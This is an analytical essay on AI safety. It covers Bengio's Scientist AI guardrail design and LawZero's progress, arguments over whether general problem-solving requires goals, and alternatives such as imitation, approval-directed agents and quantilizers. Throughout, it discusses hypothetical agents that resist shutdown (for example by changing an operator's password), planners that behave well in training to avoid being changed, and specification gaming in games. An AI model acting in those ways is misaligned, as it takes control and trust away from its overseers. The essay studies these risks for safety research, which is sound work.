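This is the same loop that chose between a van, a courier and a drone, except that the utility is 1 if both goals are met and 0 otherwise. Suppose the safety goal in the records job is that the operator can still stop the program. Starting the job in the normal way leaves the operator in control, so it scores 0.90. Changing the password has a 98% chance of finishing the job but perhaps a 1% chance of leaving the operator in control, so it scores about 0.01 and the agent doesn't do it.

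A plan can score high and still be risky. If success and harm are independent, a plan with an 80% chance of success and a 5% chance of harm scores 0.76, while a plan with a 70% chance of success and no risk of harm scores 0.70. The agent would therefore still need a guardrail that rejects any plan above a fixed level of risk.

Bengio wants to train the policy and the guardrail as a single network. If a company attaches a guardrail to an agent trained separately by reinforcement learning, the agent may learn which harmful proposals get through. He calls a fully adversarial contest between the two "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. With a single network, developers control both the policy and the guardrail, and can keep the policy's training out of areas where the guardrail is unreliable. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the system would reject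 a plan if the risk estimate wasn't reliable enough.

The optimiser's curse makes this difficult. In the earlier example, a search through a million plans found about 100 that the predictor badly overrated. If the network flagged 99% of these as uncertain, about one would remain, and a program that took the highest score would probably choose it. Rejecting uncertain plans is therefore not enough, and much of the protection would have to come from the limits on the policy's training. Bengio says his mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the uncertainty estimates.

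An agent and a guardrail that share a network also share its mistakes. If the network wrongly predicts that a solvent is harmless, the agent may propose using it and the guardrail may approve the proposal. An independent guardrail might catch the error, though a much less capable one might not.

The theorem's guarantee for the predictor depends on keeping the consequences of its answers out of training, but people want a policy because of its consequences. Bengio and colleagues say that training the predictor on live interaction with feedback would fall outside the setting they analyse. In the interview, Bengio described a way around this, in which the network would learn from records of what any agent did and what followed, and would receive no reward for the results of its own actions. This could give the policy a fixed training target, like the predictor's. He said that, by the same kind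 of mathematics, the agent would then have an exponentially small chance of achieving a difficult and harmful goal of its own accord. Outsiders can't judge that claim until they see the proof.

### What LawZero has published

The 2025 proposal, the general overview and the theory of the predictor are public, but no paper on the single-network agent appears to have come out by early December 2026. The theory paper specifies what the conversion of the data must achieve but gives no complete algorithm, and it leaves the design of agents to later work. In September 2026, Lu and Bengio cited only that paper for Scientist AI. Instead of the single network, they described a more conventional arrangement in which an external scaffold makes plans and the predictor checks them. If the scaffold proposes a software patch, for example, the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt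 an essential service or open a new security hole.

The predictor is also unfinished. In April, Bengio planned to release the data-conversion pipeline first, then a guardrail that was either small or fine-tuned from an existing open model. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components. On November 10, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as one researchers were building.

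### Can anyone keep the predictor from becoming an agent?

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, objected that an oracle like this would be too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio replied that his own agent would use essentially that conversion while preserving the safety properties. This is a good answer for people who want a safe agent, but anyone else with the predictor could delete the safety goal, which is one term in the query. Bengio accepts that somebody could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself, and said that preventing this will take international agreements as well as technical work.

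LawZero would also restrict access. Fornasiere and colleagues think it might be enough to limit users of a public version to factual questions that aren't about how agents behave. This would block a question about what an expert chemist would do to make LSD, but not the parcel loop, which uses only factual questions about when a parcel will arrive. The guardrail can also take past queries into account, which seems a more promising way to detect a loop.

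### Honest answers that do harm

An honest answer can still be dangerous, as correct instructions for making a bomb would be. The guardrail therefore estimates the effects of releasing an answer separately from whether it is true. Designers can describe the harm in ordinary language. If the description has several reasonable readings, the predictor should give some weight to each, so a refusal becomes more likely if the answer is dangerous under any of them.

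Someone still has to choose the description. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They add that theirs doesn't have to be perfect, since it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. This is reasonable for a predictor that doesn't search for gaps in the definition, but much less reassuring for the planned agent, which would choose its actions partly by how well they satisfy a safety goal and could find plans that fit the wording but still do harm.

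### Forecasts that account for their own influence

The 2025 proposal was to have the AI predict what would happen in an imagined world where it either doesn't exist or affects nothing. Like the counterfactual oracle, this removes the incentive to steer outcomes but gives up some accuracy. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor that ignores its own influence risks systematic error.

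In the newer design, the predictor instead answers a series of hypothetical questions, such as "What would the chance of a run be if the newspaper published 10%?" Each has one correct answer, and training doesn't favour any of the published figures. The scaffold then chooses between the self-consistent forecasts, so the system still chooses an outcome, but it does so by written rules that people can audit. For example, it might choose 10% over 90% because fewer people would lose their savings.

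This works only if the hypothetical answers are accurate, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The training data contains no examples of how the public reacts to a forecaster far more capable than any before it. The theory paper suggests adding small artificial cases in which a forecast affects the outcome, though these may be too simple to teach a predictor much about events like a bank run.

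### Competitors who won't wait

An honest predictor will do little good if everyone uses something else. Bengio responds that Scientist AI can use the same neural networks, hardware and raw data as current models, with changes only to the training objective and data format. He expects training to cost about the same. Running a guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the computing cost, though he thinks a specialised guardrail could be smaller. He also expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models, because it would reason in explicit steps and learn causes that still apply when circumstances change.

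LawZero hasn't yet shown this at scale. Bengio wants to train models with fewer than ten billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. He also wants to fine-tune a much larger existing model and measure whether deception falls as fine-tuning continues. Fine-tuning would be cheaper but would lose the mathematical guarantee. His team has found that even slight fine-tuning lowers the benchmark scores of most open models, probably because their developers had tuned them to the benchmarks. That makes it harder to show that the method doesn't reduce a model's ability.

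Wiblin doubted that companies would ignore a method that made their models more capable. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already do. If he is right about competition, publishing the mathematics won't be enough to persuade them. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by April, so it can't train a leading model itself. It hopes that companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, will build its method into their own models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

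A guardrail is easier to sell because a company can add one without replacing its main model. But Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* that giving predictions more influence over an agent's actions didn't reliably make the agent safer, and could make it slower and less likely to finish its tasks. The predictions were often unreliable, and the agents didn't always use them properly. These predictors were ordinary language models, so the result doesn't refute LawZero's approach. A direct test would use a Scientist AI predictor and an ordinary model of the same size as guardrails for the same agents, set both to allow the same amount of useful work, and compare how much harm each failed to block.

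## Whether general problem-solving requires goal-directedness

Premise 6 is that no equally general technique avoids the problem. Scientist AI hasn't refuted it so far, because Bengio accepts that others could turn his predictor into an agent. Before looking at other techniques, we need to settle what "equally general" and "avoids" mean, and whether general ability brings goals with it.

### What a counterexample would have to do

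A technique is equally general if it handles the same range of problems as a general oracle, including new ones, at comparable speed and price. A vast table of answers to every problem already solved would be useless against a new disease. A panel of a thousand experts could work on the new disease, but too slowly and expensively to replace an oracle that answers in seconds. Nielsen's perfect translator handles only one problem. "Comparable" is vague, but many cases are clear. Plenty of customers would pay twice as much for a safer system, but hardly any would pay a thousand times as much.

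"Avoids" is ambiguous, because there are two questions to ask about a technique:

- Does it produce a goal-directed system by itself?
- Could somebody use what it produces as a component of a goal-directed system?

The classifier of chess moves is not itself goal-directed, since it only grades moves, but a few lines of code turn it into a chess player.

One working scaffold is enough to show that a technique can be a component of a goal-directed agent, but showing that it can't requires ruling out every scaffold that anyone might write. A general technique is also probably usable as a component. "How likely is the van to arrive by noon?" is an ordinary problem, so a technique that can't handle it isn't as general as an oracle, and one that can handle it supplies what the parcel loop needs. The technique can't refuse only the loop's questions, because a human dispatcher would ask them in the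 same words. Its owner can limit who asks and how often, but the owner of an oracle can do that too.

If premise 6 is about components, it is nearly true by definition. If it is about what a technique produces by itself, it is a substantive claim, and it matters a lot to people who don't want an agent, because if general ability requires goals, even a careful owner can't get that ability without getting an agent.

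### The argument from coherence

One well-known argument for expecting very capable systems to have goals starts from the idea that they won't let others exploit them. Suppose a dispatch program prefers a van to a courier, a courier to a drone, and a drone to a van, and will pay 1 to exchange any option for one it prefers. It starts with a van. A trader sells it a drone, then a courier, then the van again. The program has its van back but is 3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

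In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents that avoid such circles. It assumes that the agent can compare any two gambles (completeness), that its preferences never go round in a circle (transitivity), and that they meet two more technical conditions, continuity and independence. There is then a utility function u such that

```
A is at least as good as B  ⇔  Σ_o P_A(o) · u(o)  ≥  Σ_o P_B(o) · u(o)
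```

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o under gamble A. The agent therefore chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, which is what the parcel program does explicitly. Levine offers such theorems as one reason to expect agents to behave this way, but adds that exact maximisation would take unlimited computing power.

In a 2021 post for AI Impacts, Katja Grace reconstructs the argument from here to goals:

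1. Whatever an agent cares about, it will sometimes do worse by its own standards if it doesn't maximise expected utility.
2. Advanced AI will tend to avoid doing worse by its own standards.
3. So advanced AI will roughly maximise expected utility.
4. Maximising expected utility is much the same as pursuing a goal.

Rohin Shah rejects the last step, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take a robot that only twitches, and define

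```
U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise
```

Over ten steps the robot scores ten, the highest score possible. It maximises expected utility, yet it won't acquire resources or resist anyone who switches it off. Grace illustrates the underlying point with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller is back where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them if they wanted to spend some time in Paris.

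Shah concludes in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that an intelligent system could choose actions without having a goal, just because someone programmed it to. A commenter suggested logical reasoning systems as an example, since they only try to prove or disprove statements. Shah agreed, but pointed out that if someone asks such a system which action would maximise a function and then acts on the answer, the resulting behaviour is goal-directed. A technique that produces no goals can therefore still yield a system that works as a component of a goal-directed agent.

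Step 1 is also open to doubt. *There are no coherence theorems* (EJT, 2023) argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid strategies that are worse than an available alternative. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap, but they need further assumptions that may be false, especially when used to defend completeness. Suppose the dispatch program can't rank a fast delivery against a careful one. A trader might get it to swap a fast delivery for a careful one, and then swap that for a slightly slower version of the fast one, which leaves it worse off than at the start. But the program can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a formal version of this kind of defence, and adds that maximising expected utility can have considerable drawbacks and few benefits.

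Grace replies to Shah that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some behaviour more likely. She also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it really has, not on those an observer could invent for it. In her example, two couples sit in two parked cars that look the same from outside. One couple is enjoying the conversation, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple is likely to drive off once they settle the argument. Similarly, a robot that twitches because of conflicting urges has a reason to resolve them, if it can notice the conflict and change itself.

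Grace guesses that this pressure favours goal-directed behaviour, but she doesn't know how strong it is. She notes that humans have stayed incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the argument may not apply to something without preferences. When she and Shah discussed this, they agreed on most of it. Shah had been arguing that being intelligent doesn't imply having any goals, whereas the pressure Grace describes acts on systems that already have weak or conflicting goals.

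An honest predictor is on Shah's side of that distinction. Suppose it gives the van a 0.70 chance of being on time and a 0.40 chance of being late. Anyone who bought two tickets at these prices, each worth 1 if its event happens, would pay 1.10 for a certain return of 1. Correcting the error makes the predictor more accurate but gives it no preference about when the parcel arrives.

The coherence argument therefore gives little reason to think that general ability creates goals in a system that had none. Training can create them much more directly because, as Levine notes, reinforcement learning builds an objective into the process. The weak or conflicting goals that result may be enough for the pressure Grace describes to act on.

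### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, made a different argument in 2023. AI systems at the time were poor at long tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact. A long real-world project keeps running into unforeseen obstacles, so a system that finishes it has to keep returning to its target. Soares calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, which implies nothing about feelings. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to say it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

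Soares adds that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Human desires for food and company once led reliably to having children, but people with the same desires later invented birth control. An AI system could likewise acquire a mix of targets that correlated with success in training. An attempt to switch it off would then be one more obstacle to reaching those targets.

The first part of this seems right about whole systems. The parcel program sent a courier to meet the stranded van because it compared the remaining ways of getting the parcel there by noon, and a program that couldn't do this would fail at longer jobs. But the predictor inside it only answered a new question about a new situation, while the loop kept the program working towards the delivery. Soares's claim therefore supports the view that an agent needs goal-directed behaviour somewhere, but it doesn't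 show that the goal has to be in the component that does most of the reasoning.

Critics also objected that the claim is hard to test without a measure of how tool-like a system is. One of them gave a 70% chance that by December 1, 2025, AI would write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. The critic was 85% confident that, if this happened, a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it, but couldn't define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept. Someone else replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about this definition, and that providing one would take substantial new science. The critic thought a poll of researchers would be enough to settle a bet.

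*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that researchers can now define and quantify goal-directedness in formal models, though only relative to a candidate utility function or a class of them. A simple test would block a system's first route to an outcome and record how often it finds another. Suppose testers try ten obstacles, and the dispatch program still delivers on time in eight cases while a fixed timetable does so in two. The program is more directed at punctual delivery than the timetable. But testers who checked only for punctual delivery would miss a second goal, such as staying in operation. Testers also have to restrict the candidate utility functions, because expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if the function covers whole histories of actions, as both Shah and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) point out.

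Agents have become far better at long tasks since 2023, which fits Soares's claim. But much of the leading agents' improvement came from reinforcement learning, so their success can't show whether long tasks require a model with goals. Testers could learn more by measuring persistence in a base model with a good scaffold, and then checking whether the model still showed any persistence without the scaffold.

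### What a capable agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. This connects agents and predictors in the opposite direction from premise 2. By an agent they mean any rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns the next action. They require the agent to be competent, but assume nothing about how developers built or trained it, or whether its preferences are coherent.

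Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Someone who knows only the agent's policy can work out an estimate P̂ such that

```
|P̂ − P|  ≤  √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

Here n is the depth of the goals, the number of sub-goals the agent can achieve in sequence. The agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent is δ, so δ = 0.1 means it always has at least 90% of the best achievable chance of success. If P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth. Reducing that error bound to 0.007 takes goals about a hundred times as deep.

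The method of extracting the estimate is ingenious. Suppose we want to know how likely a van is to arrive on time by the ring road, and the true figure is 0.7. We could proceed as follows:

1. Give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can sound the horn now, and then at most r of its next ten trips by the ring road must arrive on time. Or it can flash the lights now, and then more than r must arrive on time.
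2. See whether it starts with the horn or the lights. A competent agent picks the alternative that is more likely to succeed.
3. Repeat this for every r from 0 to 10, and note where its choice changes.

| r | Chance that at most r are on time | Chance that more than r are on time | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Lights |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Lights |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Horn |
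| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Horn |

The choice changes at 7, so the estimate is 7 out of 10. A less competent agent gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.4, the agent may choose either action when r is 7, so the change could come at 7 or 8. We can get the estimate without looking inside the agent or asking it to state a probability.

The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition on δ, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

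Others have relaxed some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act at random, as long as δ is below one half, and to agents that can't see the whole state of the world. The second extension is weaker than it sounds because the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states themselves, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever detecting that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to model the underlying world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes good average performance on a structured set of prediction tasks instead of good performance on every goal.

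Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for an agent whose goals cover only the next step. Such an agent can behave perfectly by knowing which action is best, without knowing how likely any action is to work. The theorem therefore applies to systems that handle goals with several steps. An equally general technique would also have to handle such goals. The theorem proves that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

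Their result completes a set of three relationships:

| Start with | Get | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor and a goal | A policy | Planning |
| A policy and a predictor | A goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| A policy and a goal | A predictor | Richens and colleagues' method |

A capable agent therefore contains a predictor. To get a policy from a predictor, though, someone has to add a goal and a search for actions that achieve it, as the parcel program does. So the theorem doesn't support the claim that a general predictor must have goals.

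The result does strengthen the case that any equally general technique can supply a component of a goal-directed agent. A system that only advises people what to do next counts as an agent under the definition, provided that its advice is good for enough different goals. Whatever technique produced it, the advice then contains enough information to reconstruct a predictor. In practice, this could take a great deal of work. The artificial world had 2,000 probabilities to estimate, one for each combination of state, action and next state, whereas a world with a million states and five actions would have 5 trillion. But a builder who has an adviser this good rarely needs to extract the predictor, because a scaffold can follow the advice directly.

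### General ability from many services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the most developed alternative to a single general agent. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, consists of many AI systems that each perform a task, such as translating a text or designing a part. The collection is general because some of its services develop new ones. When no existing system can solve a customer's problem, the available services may be able to build one that can.

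Suppose the parcel company wants to deliver medicines by drone for the first time. One service turns the request into a specification, which the staff correct. Others propose route-planning programs, test them in simulation, and predict which side effects people would object to. The staff then choose a program and deploy it. Each service finishes when it delivers its output, and none needs a goal that lasts until the medicines arrive.

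Drexler argues that making a system as good as possible at a bounded task is itself a bounded task. An AI translator, for example, can draw on very broad knowledge of the world and still only translate. In his view, AI can also speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself, since research is a collection of tasks too. People can guide and monitor this research from outside its fastest loop, so they need not slow it down much. Drexler therefore thinks that general agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services provide. He also argues that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. This is plausible for annual board decisions, but less so for trading and urgent repairs, where agents are most valuable.

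The main objection is that services can together form an agent. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah imagines a planner that spends an hour making a plan, and an executor that spends an hour carrying out the next step and leaves instructions for whatever follows. If the two repeat this for 1,000 hours, the system as a whole observes, plans, acts and adjusts over about six weeks. The goal persists in the instructions even though each service stops after an hour.

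Whether this is dangerous depends on how developers score the planner. If they reward it for what happens within the hour, it has almost nothing to gain from preventing a shutdown next week. If they reward it for plans likely to complete the whole project, it may recommend changing the password on the first day. How long a service runs is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead it plans.

Drexler's answer is that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent, even if we can describe each service as one. A group of rational agents need not maximise any utility function. For example, suppose three services vote on how to send a parcel:

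| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Van | Courier | Drone |
| Reliability | Courier | Drone | Van |
| Emissions | Drone | Van | Courier |

The group votes two to one for the van over the courier, for the courier over the drone, and for the drone over the van. Its preferences are therefore circular, like those of the program that lost money to the trader, even though each service's own preferences are consistent.

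This is a sound reply to the claim that services must, as a matter of logic, combine into one agent. But Grace's reply to Shah also applies here. A company that loses 3 every time its services complete the circle has a reason to put a coordinator in charge, and a coordinator that chooses whatever best serves the company's objective makes the system much more like a single agent. Drexler doesn't claim to have ruled this out. He lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study, and accepts that AI services could make it easier to develop dangerous agents.

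Drexler thought that broad abilities were best built by combining focused ones, but the leading companies train single models that do almost everything, and have moved planning and tool use inside them. The services model could still hold, because it concerns what AI systems do more than how developers implement them. One large model can translate a document for one customer and check a design for another without pursuing anything beyond either task. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, still argues that our intuitions about intelligence mislead us because every earlier example came from biological evolution.

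Drexler's model gives good reason to doubt that general problem-solving by itself must produce a goal-directed system. It doesn't show that services would cost about as much as an agent on long, unfamiliar projects, where people or other services must keep dividing the work into bounded tasks. Researchers could test this by giving the services and the agent the same base model, budget and set of new problems, and including human hours in the total cost. Even if the services did equally well, someone could still connect them to a coordinator with its own goal.

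## General techniques that choose actions in other ways

The parcel program takes the action with the highest expected utility, and most of the dangers described so far come from that rule. Several proposals use a different rule to choose or recommend actions. For each, we can ask whether it produces a goal-directed system by itself and whether somebody could use it as a component of one. Almost any general technique can be a component, so the proposals differ more on the first question and on how much ability they give up.

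### Imitating people

An imitator estimates what a person would do in the same situation and does that:

```
choose action a with probability P(a person does a | h)
```

As before, h is the history so far. The rule has no utility function. If experienced dispatchers respond to a traffic jam by sending a second courier 70% of the time and by waiting 30% of the time, the imitator chooses each action at the same rate as they do. A base language model that continues the transcript of somebody doing a task is roughly such an imitator, so imitation needs no new technology. An imitator can handle about as wide a range of tasks as the people in its training data.

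Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a good imitator would not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would then accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person. Imitators are trained to be indistinguishable from people, so better training should make this outcome less likely.

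Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that some part of an imitator could take it over. One is Yudkowsky's worry that a good predictor must choose what to think about, and could choose better if it controlled more resources. They reply that the part making these choices needs beliefs about their effects, and that the belief that they affect only the current calculation is simple and fits all its experience. A belief that the choices also affect a computer on Earth, and the world through that computer, is more complicated and fits that experience no better. This reply works well for a predictor that calculates and then answers, but less well for an agent that searches the web halfway through its reasoning, because its choices about what to think then have visible effects outside the calculation.

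Another argument is that a planner inside the network might imitate people perfectly during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goal. Cohen and Hutter point out that such a network must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner is useful only for passing along that part's output, and "a rock could do that". Training should therefore replace the planner with something simpler or put its capacity to better use. They admit that this is "not a knockdown argument".

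They also consider what happens if someone tells an imitator to continue a story about a superintelligent AI, much as the user of ChaosGPT did. A human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an accurate imitation of the author would write a vague plan that doesn't work. An imitator may also have to simulate people's planning to predict what they do, but people plan rather lazily, and calculating a plan inside a simulation doesn't carry it out.

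The argument is persuasive about extinction, but safety involves much more than avoiding extinction. People commit fraud and start wars, and systems that imitate them could do the same. If one employee in 10,000 would steal from the company given the chance, a million imitators of randomly chosen employees would include about 100 thieves. A million fast copies working together are also unlike any person in the records, so the fact that no individual has ever taken control is weaker evidence about what the copies would do.

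Critics rightly object that a system that imitates human behaviour also acquires human goals. A dispatcher who wants a parcel delivered looks for another route when the first is blocked, so an accurate imitator must do so too. Imitation therefore produces a system about as goal-directed as the people it copies. But greater capability only makes the imitator more like the original dispatcher, whereas it would make the dispatcher better at delivering parcels.

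That difference also limits imitation to roughly human ability. An imitator can be faster and cheaper than a person, but there is no reason to expect it to find a better drug than the chemists it imitates would. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to go beyond imitation. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could overcome a shortage of good data by training on its own interactions, in simulation and in the real world, which would mean replacing imitation with reinforcement learning. An imitator is also easy to use as a component of a goal-directed agent, since a scaffold can sample 100 plans from it and carry out the one with the highest expected utility.

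### Asking what an overseer would approve

Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent takes the action that a human overseer would rate highest after thinking about it at length. Its rule looks much like the parcel program's:

```
maximising an outcome:  a* = argmax_a  Σ_o P(o | h, do(a)) · U(o)
seeking approval:       a* = argmax_a  E[rating the overseer would give a, after reflection]
```

The first formula scores the results of an action, regardless of what anyone thinks of the action itself. The second scores the action, so its results matter only to the extent that the overseer foresees and cares about them. In the records job, changing the password scored 97 and starting normally scored 90. An overseer who considered both options might rate starting normally at eight out of ten and changing the password at one, so the agent would leave the password alone.

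An approval-directed agent differs from an agent that tries to obtain high ratings. A program that rates plans by the mark the manager will give the final report is trying to obtain high ratings, and it gains by deceiving the manager because the mark is an outcome. An approval-directed agent rates plans by how the manager would rate them if someone described them in advance. Most managers would rate a plan to write a misleading report very badly, even if the report would later have fooled them.

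*Abstract approval-direction* compares the proposal with designing a utility function and building an agent to maximise it. The overseer doesn't have to write down everything that matters, because the agent relies on judgements about particular actions. But a formal version would still need definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection", which are hard to define. For example, it would have to specify whether a week of reflection counts if an AI adviser supplies all the arguments.

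An approval-directed agent can do better than its overseer, because people can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had. But it is limited to actions that the overseer could come to recognise as good. When AlphaGo played its famous Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, top players at first took it for a blunder, so an approval-directed Go program would probably have chosen another move. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by giving overseers AI assistants, though the overseers would then have to trust the assistants.

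The main objection is that an agent searching for the action with the highest predicted rating may find one that the overseer wrongly thinks is excellent, or one whose rating the agent has predicted wrongly. This is another case of the optimiser's curse. Imitation is less exposed to it because people seldom search far enough to find actions that would fool them. Approving one small step at a time helps, since a single keystroke leaves less room for deception than a 50-page plan, but not when a harmless-looking step matters only because of what follows.

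The agent is indirectly goal-directed. It works towards the overseer's goals because the overseer approves of actions that serve them, and it has no separate reason to stay in operation. Anyone who wants a different agent can change the overseer. For example, the same predictor can estimate what a saboteur would approve of, with no change to the rest of the program.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how hard the system searches. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute is now called, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The program works as follows:

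1. Start with a trusted distribution D, such as the actions a careful employee might take and how likely each one is.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability.
4. Choose among these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

With q = 1 this is plain imitation, and as q approaches zero it becomes a search for the best action the employee might conceivably take.

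The attraction is a guarantee that holds even if the utility function leaves out something important. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Keeping only a fraction q of the probability means dividing by q to bring the total back to 1, so an action that survives step 3 has probability D(a)/q. The others have probability zero, and an action on the boundary gets whatever is left over. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody thought to measure. Then

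```
E_Q[c] = Σ_a Q(a) · c(a)  ≤  Σ_a (D(a)/q) · c(a) = E_D[c] / q
```

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted employee's. If the employee has a one-in-100,000 chance of doing something disastrous and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 1,000, even if the utility function ranks the disastrous action first.

The next table shows the benefit of the extra risk, given as the average quality of the chosen action in standard deviations above the employee's own average. The figures assume that the measured quality of the employee's possible actions follows a normal distribution.

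| q | Average quality | Highest possible risk of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 100 |

Each step down the table multiplies the possible risk by ten and adds less quality than the step before. A moderate q therefore provides much of the benefit, and there is little reason to choose a very small one unless excellent actions are extremely rare.

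Builders can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 100 plans from a base language model and carrying out the best. A given plan is at most 100 times as likely to appear among 100 draws as in a single draw, so the same bound applies. Each decision takes 100 times as much computing.

Repeated use weakens the protection in two ways. First, the risk accumulates. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 per decision, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent decisions is about 63%, compared with 1% for the employee. Second, a harmful plan may consist of several steps. If it has three, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being what the employee does next, the employee completes the plan one time in a billion. A program that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01 can raise the chance of each step to one in ten, and the chance of the whole plan to one in 1,000.

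Quantilizing the whole plan once would limit its chance to one in ten million. But then the program has to compare plans for the entire job, including how to respond to whatever happens, and it can only choose from the best 1% of the plans an employee might follow. That is a serious drawback for a long and unfamiliar project.

A system that settles for "good enough" might build a maximiser to do the work, since a maximiser's results are certainly good enough. MIRI explains that a quantilizer needn't do this if delegating to a maximiser is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. That assumption was reasonable in 2015 but is less so now that people hand work to AI agents every day. If the trusted distribution is based on employees who delegate one job in five to an agent, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could delegate every time without breaking its bound.

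*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested whether quantilizers avoid exploiting a flawed score in three simple games. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finish line, but the program scored the car by how far right it was, so an ordinary reinforcement learner parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a simulated hopper scored points for leaning forward and learned to fall over. In the third, a pinball game, trapping the ball between two bumpers earned points that the designer didn't want to count.

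Quantilizers trained on human play achieved the designer's real aim better than the reinforcement learners did in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopper game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The networks were small and only approximated the quantilizer rule, and the theory's guarantee applies to the pinball game, while the method did best in a different game.

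Carey also worked out when the guarantee justifies using a quantilizer. Suppose employees cause unmeasured harm worth 0.5 points per job on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most 5 points of this harm on average, so it is worth using only if it raises the measured score by more than 4.5 points. If the utility function can also miss very large benefits, imitation or full optimisation may have a better guarantee.

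More recent theory supports the general idea of limiting the search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a designer who can convey only a limited amount of information about what matters. Unless that amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the resulting score causes a catastrophe. But with any given amount of information, the designer could specify some score that improves on the present when an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities maximises it. The result doesn't show how to find that score or how much optimisation is safe, so in practice someone still has to choose q without a guarantee of safety.

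### When the trusted distribution is learned

The bound compares the quantilizer with D, and nobody has a complete list of what a careful employee might do. A builder has to train a model to imitate employees and use that as D. The same difficulty affects a common method for training language models, in which developers apply reinforcement learning but penalise the model for drifting too far from its base model. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence:

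```
KL(π ‖ β) = Σ_a π(a) · log₂( π(a) / β(a) )
```

Here π is the new policy and β is the base model. If the base model gives an action a one-in-1,000 chance and the new policy always takes it, the divergence is about 10 bits.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why a policy can stay close to an imitation of a person without staying close to the person. Suppose an employee would never disable an alarm, but a model trained on the employee's records gives that action a 1% chance because nothing in the records rules it out. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the employee, because it sometimes does something the employee never would.

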